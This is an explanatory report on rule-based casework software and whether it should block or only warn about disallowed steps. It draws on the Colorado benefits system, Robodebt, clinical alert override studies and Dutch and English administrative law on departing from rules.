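According to Citron, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system from September 2004 to April 2007, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that did not exist in law. Another denied it to pregnant women. Other rules wrongly favoured applicants, such as one that approved food stamps for students who worked less than the twenty hours a week that federal law required.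 Citron also cites a 2006 state audit that found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases, though some of these errors may not have come from incorrect rules. Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 over errors in processing food stamps, according to a case study by the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

County workers reviewed the system's results and issued the final decisions, so in principle they could have stopped all of these errors. Citron blames automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. Her evidence comes from research on other kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how often officials catch errors. Some workers in Colorado clearly did notice errors, and they entered fictitious data to get around the faulty rules. Officials there published 5,943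 pages of workarounds.

Entering a made-up income may get a cancer patient the right decision, but it leaves a false fact in the file, where it can affect the next calculation. It also hides the faulty rule, because the record shows an ordinary approval. The workers had no way to state openly that the rule was wrong and the patient qualified. The system also did not record which facts and rules produced each result, so workers could not easily trace a suspected mistake. A newspaper reported the problem with the cancer rule in May 2005, but programmers did not correct it until March 2007.

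Colorado still uses the system, according to *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) by the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an anti-poverty group. The Georgetown case study found that one moderately complex application could take a worker through 80 screens, which leaves little time to check the result against the law.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that automatically matched data to find people whom the welfare agency had supposedly overpaid, and then raised debts against them. In some cases, as Hulstijn notes, the computer worked out the debt from estimates. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year, although the benefit depended on what the person had earned in each one. Suppose a student earned $13,000 from a job between July and December and claimed benefits from January, after the job ended. The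 Australian income year runs from July to June, so averaging gives $500 for each of its 26 fortnights, including those in which the student earned nothing. The system would then treat the student as having hidden income and owing money.

The system's fault was as much legal as factual, because average income does not establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Witt and colleagues report that the system's legal errors led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and resulted in a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The judge in that case called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

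Caseworkers had less chance to stop these errors than their counterparts in Colorado. In the scheme's first form, the matching and assessment were automated, so no official had to look at a case before a debt notice went out. The recipient had to find the mistake and prove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. An official who took up a complaint might correct that debt, but the same calculation would continue for everyone else.

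### Wrong in either direction

An "allowed" or "not allowed" label applies a reading of the law, made by the people who encoded the rule, to the facts in one file. Either label can be wrong. Colorado's system, for example, refused Medicaid to women who were entitled to it and gave food stamps to students who were ineligible.

The two errors come to light in different ways. A woman who is wrongly refused Medicaid has a strong reason to object, while a student who wrongly receives food stamps has none, and may hear of the mistake only when the authority wants the money back. A tool that warns only about forbidden steps also gives the caseworker no reason to check a step wrongly marked as allowed. On the Amsterdam screen, that step would have the same dark blue button as steps that are allowed.

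## Blocking an action, or warning and letting it through

When a tool computes that a step is not allowed, its designers must decide what happens if the caseworker wants to take the step anyway. For example, a caseworker may believe that the approval letter should go out to the applicant for tax remission whose income is 26 over the limit. The software can hide the step, block it, warn the caseworker and let it through, or let it through silently and log it.

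### Four responses to the same status

If the software hides the step, the screen shows only what the rule model permits, so the button for the approval letter does not appear. This keeps the screen simple, but caseworkers can hardly ask why a button is missing if they have never seen it. Florida's online benefits form had this effect on relatives who wanted to apply for a child.

A hard block leaves the button on the screen but disables it, perhaps with a message. The caseworker now knows that a rule prevents the action and can take the matter to a colleague or a developer. The caseworker can still get round the block by writing the letter outside the software, or by changing the facts in the file until the button works, as the county workers in Colorado did.

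With a warning, the caseworker sees that the income is over the limit and decides whether to stop or continue, possibly after giving a reason. This leaves the decision to the caseworker but interrupts their work.

With silent logging, the letter goes out without interrupting anyone, and the software adds the breach to a record that someone may read later. But the caseworker doesn't find out in time to reconsider, and the applicant may have the letter before a reviewer opens the record.

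The same law can take several of these forms in different clinics' software. North Carolina's STOP Act limits how much opioid medicine a doctor may prescribe, and administrators at hospitals and clinics added prompts to their electronic record systems in response. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, which draws on interviews with administrators and prescribers, distinguishes passive alerts that need no response, soft stops that a prescriber can close without making a decision, and hard stops that require a response before the prescriber can continue. Some systems also filled in a default amount, typically three, five or seven days' supply. One administrator said the alerts made it impossible to prescribe more than the limit, while some prescribers remembered a yes/no question about whether they were complying.

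### The case for letting breaches happen

Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that no system can prevent every violation by design, and they give four reasons:

- Different people may interpret the same norm differently.
- Conflicting norms may apply to the same case.
- The right reading of a norm, or the right legal description of the facts, may depend on the particular case.
- An obligation may require a person to do something that software cannot make them do, or that designers choose not to force because they want to preserve the person's freedom of choice.

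They conclude that systems should let violations occur, make them visible and include some response, such as a penalty or compensation.

The first three reasons concern how far anyone should trust the label. A hard block makes one interpretation final in practice, because a caseworker who reads the article differently cannot act on that reading. A block also hides conflicts between norms. eFLINT shows a clash between a statute and a policy rule only as "not allowed", and blocking on that status would give the policy rule more force than the statute. The daughter who visits only once a week but stays for two days illustrates the third reason. A municipality that wrote "twice a week" into a block would have to refuse her a parking permit or get a developer to change the rule for everyone.

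The last reason is that blocking cannot enforce a duty to act. Software can stop a caseworker from sending a letter, but it cannot make them examine a file that has lain untouched for seven weeks. It can show the deadline and record the breach if the caseworker misses it. Software could enforce such a duty only by making the decision itself, which would leave no caseworker to oversee it.

Blocking can also make the record inaccurate. If the software blocks the approval letter and the caseworker types one by hand, the resident has a remission that is missing from the case system. A tool that lets the step through and marks it, as eFLINT does, keeps the file consistent with what happened. Repeated breaches of one rule can also lead someone to check whether the rule is wrong. Colorado's workarounds made that check harder.

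These points count against a system that prevents *every* violation, but they don't rule out blocking some actions. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also accept prevention. They describe checks made before a system runs as a way to prevent as much non-compliance as possible, and add checks during and after the run for whatever depends on what people do.

### The case for hard blocks

A block makes most sense where there is no discretion to protect. Zandvoort's collection officer has no power to remit the tourist tax, so a button that lets the officer do it anyway serves no lawful purpose. The same goes for a button that lets a temp sign decisions in the officer's place. A warning would suggest that they have a choice, which the law does not give them.

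Another candidate for blocking is the four-eyes principle, under which some of the organisations Verheijen studied require two officials to approve a step. If the first official can click past a warning and complete the action alone, the rule no longer guards against a careless or dishonest official.

Blocking also helps ensure that officials treat people alike. The head of department who refused a grant to a student with a car would have found that harder if the software had blocked grounds that are not in the law. If a system lets officials depart from the rules for good reasons, they can also do so for bad ones, at least until someone reads the record. Officials also make mistakes, and one of Verheijen's interviewees said that a lack of knowledge about the relevant norms and how to apply them led to errors and late decisions.

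Blocking is risky because the rule may be encoded wrongly. If Colorado's cancer rule had been a hard block, a county worker who knew the law could not have overridden it to approve the patient. A warning protects the patient only if the worker notices the mistake and dares to act, but a block would remove even that weak safeguard. The case for blocking therefore depends on how sure the authority is of the rule and the facts, and on whether someone can lift the block quickly.

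### Regimentation, optional constraints and skipped steps

Computer scientists discussed this choice long before anyone built a compliance tool for municipalities. They call the blocking approach *regimentation*, a term that goes back to a 1993 chapter by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. Jones and Sergot argued that law, computer systems and many kinds of organisation are, at the right level of abstraction, systems of norms. *Normative Systems* quotes that position as a starting point for comparing laws with the access policies of information systems. In a regimented system, whatever the norms forbid cannot happen, so the software doesn't need to represent breaches. If people can break a rule, the designer has to model what ought to happen separately from what does happen.

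Research on software agents, programs that act on behalf of different parties, has leaned towards regimentation. Bench-Capon notes in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* that its techniques often rely heavily on software to prevent violations, and also discusses sanctions and rewards. For officials, the equivalent of a sanction might be a conversation with a supervisor, which can happen only if the breach was possible and someone saw it.

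Declare, a prototype workflow system, can either block an action or warn the user and let it through. Older workflow systems prescribe a sequence of steps. In Declare, the designer lists the activities and adds constraints, and users may do anything that the constraints do not exclude. Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, in *DECLARE*, give the example of a hotel where staff must bill every room service at some later point. The system's underlying logic expresses this as □(*A* → ◇*B*), or "always, if *A* happens, then *B* eventually happens". The receptionist may do other things in between and may put three room services on one bill.

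The designer marks each constraint as mandatory or optional, and the system enforces only the mandatory ones. In a hotel, for example, billing for room service is mandatory. Billing for additional cleaning is optional because the management wants to charge only guests who behaved irresponsibly, and the receptionist has to judge who did. If the receptionist tries to close a guest's file without billing for additional cleaning the guest received, the system shows a warning, and the receptionist can cancel or go ahead.

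A casework tool could borrow three parts of the warning: the group the rule belongs to, such as "Tourism Ministry Policy" or "Hotel Policy"; a level from 1 to 10 for how serious a violation would be; and a message, written by the designer, that advises the user what to consider. An authority could use the groups to separate statutes from its own policy rules, so that a caseworker would see at once which kind of rule they were about to break. The level is harder to set, because someone would have to decide in advance how serious each breach is, regardless of who the applicant is.

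Even the mandatory constraints have limits. One requires a guest who checks out to pay. Pesic and colleagues point out that a guest who leaves without checking out never triggers it, so the system cannot make that guest pay.

Case-handling software uses roles to control who may bypass a step, whereas Declare controls which rules a user may break. It shows workers the whole case, not just the data for the current step as older workflow systems did, and lets them decide how to reach the goal. Günther's *Modeling the Case Handling principles with Colored Petri Nets* lists "skip" and "redo" roles among the basic features of case handling. The designer can name who may carry out a step, who may skip it and who may redo it. An authority could let an experienced caseworker skip a request for payslips that are already in another file, while a new colleague would have to send the request.

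FLOWer, a Dutch product of this type, shows a drawback of adding flexibility to a fixed sequence. According to Pesic and colleagues, a user who wants to redo one earlier step must also redo every step that came after it. Skipping a superfluous form and skipping the applicant's chance to respond are also the same operation in the software, although the second may make the decision unlawful.

Danish researchers developed a related notation, dynamic condition response (DCR) graphs, and Danish municipalities have worked with the researchers on tools for social casework. Each activity is a box, and arrows between the boxes represent the rules. One type of arrow makes an activity a condition for another, so that a caseworker cannot, for example, grant a benefit before hearing the citizen. Another makes an activity a required response, which stays pending until someone carries it out. Other arrows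 remove activities from a case or bring them back as circumstances change. In the standard version, the engine lets users perform only the activities that are currently enabled, so a condition is a hard block. A pending response works like a duty, because the engine can show it and treat the case as unfinished but cannot carry it out. Caseworkers have freedom because the graph leaves most orderings unrestricted, and the designer has to foresee where they will need it.

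### Verheijen's interviews and prototype

Verheijen interviewed seven people to find out what people in government would need from a tool based on eFLINT. Some handled cases, and others turned laws and policies into procedures or software. Verheijen selected them for their work, and five already knew eFLINT at least slightly, so they were probably more open to such a tool than the average caseworker.

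In online interviews held in Dutch, Verheijen asked who could overrule a "not allowed", how, and whether the person had to give a reason. The results cover overruling in less detail than the questions did, but they record that people working on the same case have different levels of authority and that some actions require a particular level. Most participants wanted warnings about approaching deadlines, which their existing systems gave with traffic-light colours.

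In the design that followed, the page for a case lists completed steps and possible next steps separately. Each next step has a name, a legal status, a button to carry it out and, where needed, the relevant sources. If a step is not allowed, its button has a red border and the page explains why. The caseworker can still carry out the step after seeing the warning and entering a justification. The step then moves to the completed list with a red sign, which the caseworker can expand to read about the violation.

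The prototype that people tested lacked the warning, the motivation field and the explanation, and clicking the red sign did nothing. Everyone who logged in had the same access, so the prototype could not distinguish users who had the authority to overrule from those who did not.

Before the tests, Verheijen went through the tasks alone and checked at each point whether users would know what to do, find the right button and understand the result. Verheijen predicted that the sign's lack of feedback would be a problem and that users might not notice that changing a fact also changed the statuses. Verheijen also noted that the words "NOT allowed" could make users think they had already done something wrong, when the label only described a step they might take next.

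The first of the six user tests showed that the prototype was too unfinished to produce useful results, so Verheijen postponed the others, and the first participant came back to test the improved version. The participants thought aloud and got little or no help with four tasks:

1. Create a case for a single 30-year-old in Utrecht with an income of 1,000 and a child living at home.
2. Check whether a violation had occurred in an existing case.
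3. Change the new case so that the child no longer lived at home.
4. Carry out the action in the case with the nearest deadline.

The second task confused all the participants. They saw the red sign and expected it to relate to the violation, but could not tell whether they had finished. One clicked on the sign, saw nothing happen and concluded that the answer was somewhere else. The sign caught their attention and conveyed most of its meaning, but it did not show which rule the step had broken. The wording of the task may have added to the confusion. Participants often asked to hear it again, and Verheijen then told them to find the case first and look for a violation afterwards.

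Everyone completed the third task, but some didn't notice that the edit had changed which actions were allowed. The thesis doesn't report how many. In practice, missing such a change could be more dangerous than an unclear sign. A caseworker might look at the statuses in the morning, correct the household details after a phone call, and then send a letter that is no longer allowed. Highlighting the statuses that an edit has just changed would be a simple remedy.

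In the interviews afterwards, most participants missed the legal sources and the reasoning behind the statuses. Most had also misread a red clock beside a case as meaning that the deadline had passed, when it meant that the deadline was very near. All of them called the prototype a step in the right direction, but only a few saw a use for it in their own work as it stood. One thought that such a system could support inexperienced colleagues.

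None of the four tasks required anyone to go against a status, so the tests show how people read signs and labels but not how they would decide whether to override one.

### The Amsterdam successor

In their version, Steketee and colleagues restored part of the missing warning. When a user clicks the red button of a disabled action, the tool asks them to confirm that they intend to perform it. If they confirm, the action goes ahead as a violation.

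The published description includes the prompt but no field for a reason. A reviewer could see that somebody had gone ahead, but would have to ask them why. The button's colour is also the only sign of its status. One of Verheijen's interviewees was colour-blind, so the earlier design was meant to add other visual differences to the colours.

Because the tool does not link to articles of law, a user cannot tell from the prompt whether a statute or a municipal policy rule is involved. Developers can create user roles, but the rules cannot yet refer to them, so the tool cannot require a second official's approval or let only senior staff confirm a red button. It also lacks the simulation that several interviewees had wanted, which would show the effect of a step or a new rule in advance.

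Steketee and colleagues raise another design choice that affects warnings. The screen currently starts with actions, but it could start with the duties in a case and their deadlines, and list under each duty the actions that would fulfil it. They want to build both versions and compare them in user tests. A screen that starts with actions has no good place to warn about an omission, since there is no button for doing nothing, whereas one that starts with duties could turn an unanswered application red.

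### How doctors respond to warnings

The Dutch prototypes have produced no measurements of how people react to a warning, but hospitals have many. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against rules about doses, allergies and dangerous combinations, and shows an alert if it finds a problem. Like a casework tool, it applies human-written rules to the facts in a file, and a professional decides.

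*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and the rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings, many of them irrelevant, stop paying attention to any of them.

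Doctors may have good reason to override many alerts, so a high override rate does not by itself show carelessness. The review found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to more than 90% in another, so the override rate is of little use for judging doctors until someone has checked the individual cases. Researchers also lack a common definition of alert fatigue, and only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

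The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are often uninformative. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons, such as "Will monitor", reveal little about whether the doctor was tired of alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease appeared 1,243 times, and users overrode it 742 times, choosing a reason from a list. Most often they chose that they would measure the blood pressure again (283 times), review the patient's chart (188) or discuss it with the patient (179). These are promises to act later, and the alert could not check whether anyone kept them. The 98 comments that users typed were more informative. Some said the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, some disagreed with the recommendation, and others left the matter to another doctor. Caseworkers who could choose from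 a list would probably also pick whatever closed the window fastest.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, compared three strengths of alert in one rule-based system, using all outpatient and emergency prescriptions from 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software flagged 123,914 prescriptions, just under 5% of the total. The hospital had assigned each rule an alert level, which determined what the doctor had to do when a prescription was flagged.

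| Level of alert | What the doctor has to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The reminders had almost no effect, and alerts had more effect the more effort it took to override them. But the hospital did not assign the alert levels at random. It had downgraded alerts about doubtful indications, meaning prescriptions for a condition the drug may not suit, to reminders because it considered them low-risk. Doctors might have ignored those alerts at any level. Nobody checked the flags against an independent medical judgment either, so the stopped prescriptions were not necessarily wrong.

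At the warning level, doctors could usually get a flagged prescription through by writing a reason. They gave reasons for 25,844 flagged prescriptions, and the system stopped only 3% of those. A pharmacist could review the reason, but if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions in the whole year and disapproved of 220. Doctors accepted that verdict 160 times and rejected it 60 times, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions were issued. Having to write a reason may make a doctor think again, which could explain part of the 54%.

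A warning also depends on the rule behind it. For children aged 3 to 11, the right dose of a common nasal spray is one puff in each nostril. The hospital's ordering screen filled in "2" by default, meaning two puffs per nostril, but the checking software treated it as the total for both. Until April 2024, the software therefore passed most of the children's overdoses as "rational" and gave no alert. From January to March, it flagged two to four wrong doses of the spray a month. After pharmacists found the mismatch and revised the rule in April, it flagged 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors' prescriptions for the spray produced 17,729 such flags, and 85% of those prescriptions were stopped. Doctors evidently responded when an alert was specific and easy to act on.

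### The trial of a near-hard stop

In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested the effect of making an alert much harder to override. They used what they called a "nearly hard stop" for orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding in patients taking warfarin.

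According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, a soft stop only issues an alert, while a hard stop blocks the order. The nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either this version or the hospital's existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

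A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group and 13.5% of the 148 in the other group. The inconvenience made a large difference, but clinicians in the nearly-hard-stop group still went ahead after 83 alerts, more than four in ten.

After about six months, the university's review board ended the trial early because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had received one of the drugs late, and the delays were dangerous. Two of them had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, although people sometimes cite the trial as one that harmed patients.

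The board had at first refused to approve the trial for the opposite reason. Its members thought the new alert would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave half the clinicians with the old arrangement. The alert did change behaviour, as they expected, but they had not foreseen that some patients, such as certain patients with HIV, needed both drugs. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received the combination. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor.

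Other evidence on hard stops is thin. According to TechTarget, a trade publication, one review found only one study that directly compared hard and soft stops on an outcome of care. The hard stop saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. No study had compared how often patients were harmed under each. Three of the ten studies that covered users' experience found that staff disliked hard stops and invented workarounds. Research on alerts in general is also weak. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only two of 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes.

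### What carries over to casework

The 80% override rate among doctors does not apply to casework. Doctors know their patients, are responsible for the treatment and are used to relying on their own judgment. But the officials in Colorado let hundreds of thousands of wrong results through. Warnings fail in hospitals because doctors ignore them, but in casework they may fail because officials obey them too readily.

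The effect of effort probably does carry over from clinics to offices, since clicking away a window takes no more thought in one than in the other. The Amsterdam tool's confirmation prompt requires more effort than the Shanghai hospital's reminder, which required no response, and less than its warning, which required a reason. If caseworkers see the prompt several times a day on steps they consider routine, they will most likely learn to confirm without reading. Requiring a reason would slow them down more, but the hospital data suggest that this would also become a formality unless a colleague read the reasons and had more than 30 seconds to do so.

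Delay matters less in most casework than in hospitals. A doctor may need the antibiotic that day, but an authority usually has weeks to decide on tax remission, so a caseworker can wait until the next day for a supervisor to lift a block. An emergency payment to a family without food is more urgent, and for decisions like that even a near-hard stop needs someone on call who can lift it.

Agencies should also be careful about what they count as success. The Philadelphia researchers counted an order as a success if the clinician gave it up, a measure that missed the delays in four patients' treatment. An agency that measured its tool by the share of warnings caseworkers obeyed would have counted every cancer patient Colorado's system wrongly refused as a success. It would be better to have a lawyer re-examine a random sample of cases, including ones where the caseworker followed the warning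 and ones where the tool gave none.

Tang and colleagues recommend matching the strength of the alert to the risk, with mandatory blocks for drugs that a patient must not take, warnings for doses and reminders for low-risk matters. A public authority could do something similar, but it would have to sort its rules by legal character as well as risk. A hard block suits an act that the official has no power to take, or one that still lacks a required second signature. Statutory conditions that need interpretation call for a warning with a reason, because the tool contains only one reading of them. A policy rule should not trigger a hard block, since the authority must sometimes depart from it. Working instructions that protect no one outside the office may need only a log entry.

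If the authority doesn't assign anyone to decide which rules block an action and which only trigger a warning, the decision falls to whoever builds the screen. This is a small instance of the shift Bovens and Zouridis described, in which discretion moved from officials to system designers as agencies automated. The authority's lawyers and experienced caseworkers are better placed to decide for each rule, and to change the decision when overrides suggest it was wrong.

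## When an official may lawfully depart from a rule

A tool can match its warnings to the legal character of each rule only if it identifies which kind of obstacle a "not allowed" message represents. The same red button can stand for at least four kinds, which differ in whether an official may lawfully go ahead and in what happens to the decision if the official goes ahead unlawfully.

### Four obstacles behind one label

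The official may have no power to depart from the rule, as with Zandvoort's tourist tax. Sometimes the power belongs to somebody else. The collection officer holds the power to remit, and caseworkers use it under a mandate, which is permission to decide in the officer's name. If a temp cannot grant remission because they have no mandate, a colleague who has one still can.

The official may also have the power, but a condition for using it is not met, as when the applicant's income is over the limit. If a statute or binding regulation sets the condition, the official cannot waive it unless the law allows this.

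A policy rule, such as the twice-a-week test for carers' parking permits, may lead to a different result, but it is only a limit the authority has placed on its own discretion.

Finally, the official may have skipped a step, such as getting a second signature or giving the applicant a chance to respond. Some steps are legal duties and others are office instructions, and a rule model can encode both as preconditions.

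| Obstacle | Can going ahead be lawful? | If the official goes ahead unlawfully |
|---|---|---|
| No power | No, though a colleague may have the power | A court can annul the decision, and the authority can adopt it only if it had the power itself |
| A legal condition fails | Only by a route in the law, such as a hardship clause | The decision takes effect but is open to challenge |
| A policy rule points the other way | Yes, and sometimes the official must depart from it | The decision takes effect but is open to challenge |
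| A step was skipped | Yes, if the law permits skipping it or the step is only an office instruction | The decision is often valid but irregular |

### What happens to an unlawful decision

In Dutch law, an unlawful decision normally counts as valid until the authority withdraws it or a court annuls it. If nobody objects within six weeks, it becomes final, and courts will then generally treat it as lawful even if it broke the law. English lawyers describe a decision outside an authority's powers as void, but somebody still has to ask a court to say so, normally within three months, and people act on the decision as if it were valid until the court does.

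The outcome in practice therefore depends heavily on who has a reason to complain. People who wrongly receive remission will not object, so the authority has to correct its own mistake, and the principle of legal certainty limits how far it can do that. The authority will find it hard to recover the money from someone who gave correct information and could not have known about the error.

The authority can repair some defects in a decision. If a temp signed without a mandate, the collection officer can adopt the decision when someone objects. A waiver of the tourist tax can't be repaired this way, because nobody in the office had the power to give one. For breaches such as a skipped step, article 6:22 of the General Administrative Law Act lets the authority or the court uphold the decision if the breach plausibly did not disadvantage anyone. They would probably uphold a correct grant that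 lacks a countersignature, but might not uphold a refusal if the applicant never got the chance to explain a payslip that contradicted the form.

### How eFLINT treats the same decision

eFLINT is close to Dutch law on failed conditions, since a forbidden act still takes effect. Van Binsbergen and colleagues made this the rule only in the third version of the language, in 2023. In earlier versions a developer had to force the effects of an act that was not permitted. A developer who wants the old behaviour back can write `When Enabled` behind an effect, but the record would then omit a remission that stands until someone undoes it.

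The match is poor when the person acting lacks the power to act. In the paper's auction example, only the auctioneer may start the bidding on an object. If a bidder does so, the program records a violation but still puts the object on display.

A developer can prevent this by attaching the power to the effect and leaving the other conditions on the permission. The earlier sketch of the remission act could then look like this:

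```
Fact mandate Identified by caseworker
Open Fact hardship-found Identified by applicant

Act grant-remission
  Actor caseworker
  Recipient applicant
  Holds when application(applicant)
  Conditioned by mandate(caseworker)
    , income <= income-limit || hardship-found(applicant)
  Creates remission-granted(applicant)
    When mandate(caseworker)
```

If the temp sends the letter, the program records a violation and no remission. If a caseworker with a mandate sends it to someone over the limit, the program records both.

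The line about hardship, where `||` means "or", also allows the act if the law lets the official make an exception and the official has found that the exception applies. Without that line, the model would mark a lawful exception as a breach. Because `hardship-found` is an open type, the program has to stop and prompt the caseworker about hardship when an applicant is over the limit, so the caseworker considers it before the screen shows "not allowed".

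The sketch treats the mandate as a yes-or-no fact, but a real mandate may cover ordinary grants and leave hardship cases to a senior official.

### Exceptions to a statutory condition

A hardship clause lets an authority depart from a legal norm in special cases. UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, explains in its *Verdiepingsnotitie bij de notitie regels zijn regels* that an official who uses one acts within the law, because the law itself provides for the exception. The note's example is article 76 of the WIA, the act on income for people whose illness or disability limits their work. UWV also tells its staff to look for such clauses as part of handling a case. An official who never checks for one has therefore not applied the law fully, even if they applied the main rule correctly.

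Without a hardship clause, the official has to rely on proportionality, which article 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act requires. But the article's first paragraph lets a statute restrict the weighing of interests. This has the greatest effect on a bound power, which an authority must use in a fixed way once the statutory conditions are met. Blomen (2024) explains in a tax law journal that the authority may not apply the proportionality principle where an Act of parliament creates the bound power.

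The Dutch childcare benefits affair showed how much harm this can do. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. The Council of State, the highest general administrative court, held that the statute required this all-or-nothing approach and left no room for proportionality. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the same statute did allow proportionality. A rule model built in 2018 would have faithfully encoded the courts' earlier reading, and a caseworker who overrode it would have acted unlawfully by the standards of the time.

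Dutch courts accept a narrow exception for Acts of parliament, based on a 1989 Supreme Court ruling. A court may decline to apply a provision if circumstances that parliament did not take into account would make the result contrary to general principles of law. Regulations below the level of an Act have less protection, and courts can review them for proportionality.

### Policy rules in the Netherlands and England

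Article 4:84 requires an authority to follow its policy rule unless special circumstances would make the consequences for someone disproportionate to the rule's purposes. In that case, the official must depart from the rule. Officials may not depart from it in ordinary cases, because routine departures would amount to changing the policy without publishing the change.

For years, authorities could argue that circumstances were not "special circumstances" if they had already considered them when they wrote the rule. The Council of State rejected that argument in a ruling of 26 October 2016, so officials now have to consider foreseen circumstances too.

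UWV's *Notitie regels zijn regels* tells staff that the more often a situation occurs, the harder it is to call it special, but it need not be unique. Even a few hundred cases could qualify, for example if the situation cannot arise again. If a policy rule is unfair to a whole category of people, UWV tells staff to contact a central legal team so that the agency can change the rule, rather than depart from it case by case.

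Policy rules also save work because, as IPLO notes, an authority may give reasons for a decision by referring to the fixed practice in its policy rule. But an official who departs from the rule has to explain the departure.

English law starts from the opposite concern, that an authority will unlawfully "fetter" its discretion by refusing to consider exceptions to its policy. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The government could give businesses grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to give none for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges accepted that a department handling many applications could have such a policy, even a precise one, so long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The department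 had listened, and the company lost.

The English rule therefore governs how officials decide, while the Dutch rule also governs the result. A Dutch authority that hears the case of the daughter who comes once a week but stays for two days, and then refuses the permit without a good answer, may still have broken article 4:84. English courts have moved partly towards the Dutch position. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an authority must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to.

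A hard block enforcing the £25 limit would stop officials from considering British Oxygen's argument. A warning that caseworkers always obey would have nearly the same effect, but less visibly.

### A reform that has become smaller

In 2024 the Dutch government consulted the public on a bill to strengthen the safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act, partly in response to the childcare benefits affair. Two of the bill's proposals would change the meaning of "not allowed".

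One proposed amendment would add a few words to article 3:4 of the Awb. In the wording quoted in the advice of the Hoge Raad, the Dutch Supreme Court, harm must not be disproportionate even where a statute limits the interests to be weighed. According to the explanatory memorandum, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Consultatieversie Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*, this would make a proportionality test possible for every decision, including those under bound powers in Acts of parliament.

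The other concerns article 4:84. The memorandum would write the case law on foreseen circumstances into the Act. A draft text on the government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen, does this by deleting the words "because of special circumstances", so that the test would be only whether the result is disproportionate.

The highest courts disagreed about the change to article 3:4. In advice from July 2024, the social security court objected that the change would turn a bound power in another Act into a partly free one, which the general Act does not normally do. CRvB (2024) also found the relationship between the two Acts poorly explained, since parliament can always exclude the general Act expressly. The CBb, the court for many disputes between businesses and the state, understood the wish for a general "safety valve". Blomen doubts the government's claim that the affair could happen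 again without the amendment. The Council of State's change of mind in 2019 supports that doubt, because it needed no new law. However, parents had already been repaying for years by then.

The government has since narrowed the bill, more because of cost than legal argument. According to Gemeente.nu's *Stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (2026), a news report of 14 September, the organisations that would carry out the bill estimated in sixty assessments that it would cost €300 million a year or more. The government had set aside €10 million a year from 2030. The organisations mostly thought they could manage the codification of existing case law on proportionality, but they were worried about the wider test. The government has dropped several other proposals for now, including a right to have obvious errors corrected. It is still examining whether it can keep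 the wider test for exceptional cases, and has said that routine mass decisions could continue as before.

The first question in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden over stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking* (2026), the interior minister's 21 October answers to MPs, is when parliament will receive the decision on the bill's final content. Article 4:84 still contains "special circumstances", and a tool should encode that version.

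Parliament can also make room for exceptions in a specific Act. The lower house passed a bill on enforcement in social security on 2 July 2026, according to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The bill is meant to make more fitting enforcement possible, according to its full title (Tweede Kamer, *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, 2026). If it becomes law, the rules behind the warnings in benefits offices will change, and someone will have to encode them again.

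### The case against wide override powers

A strict limit at least treats applicants with the same income alike. Suppose two applicants both have an income of 1,600, but only one has a caseworker who is willing to click through the warning. Just one of them would then have to pay the tax, and neither could discover why.

Override powers can also undermine the people who make the rules. An elected council, or a minister answerable to parliament, set the income limit, and a caseworker who ignores it gives away public money without authority. Exceptions may even reduce the pressure to fix bad laws. The memorandum to the 2024 bill warns that the general Act cannot serve as a safety net for laws that are badly thought out or too strict, and that those laws must themselves be corrected.

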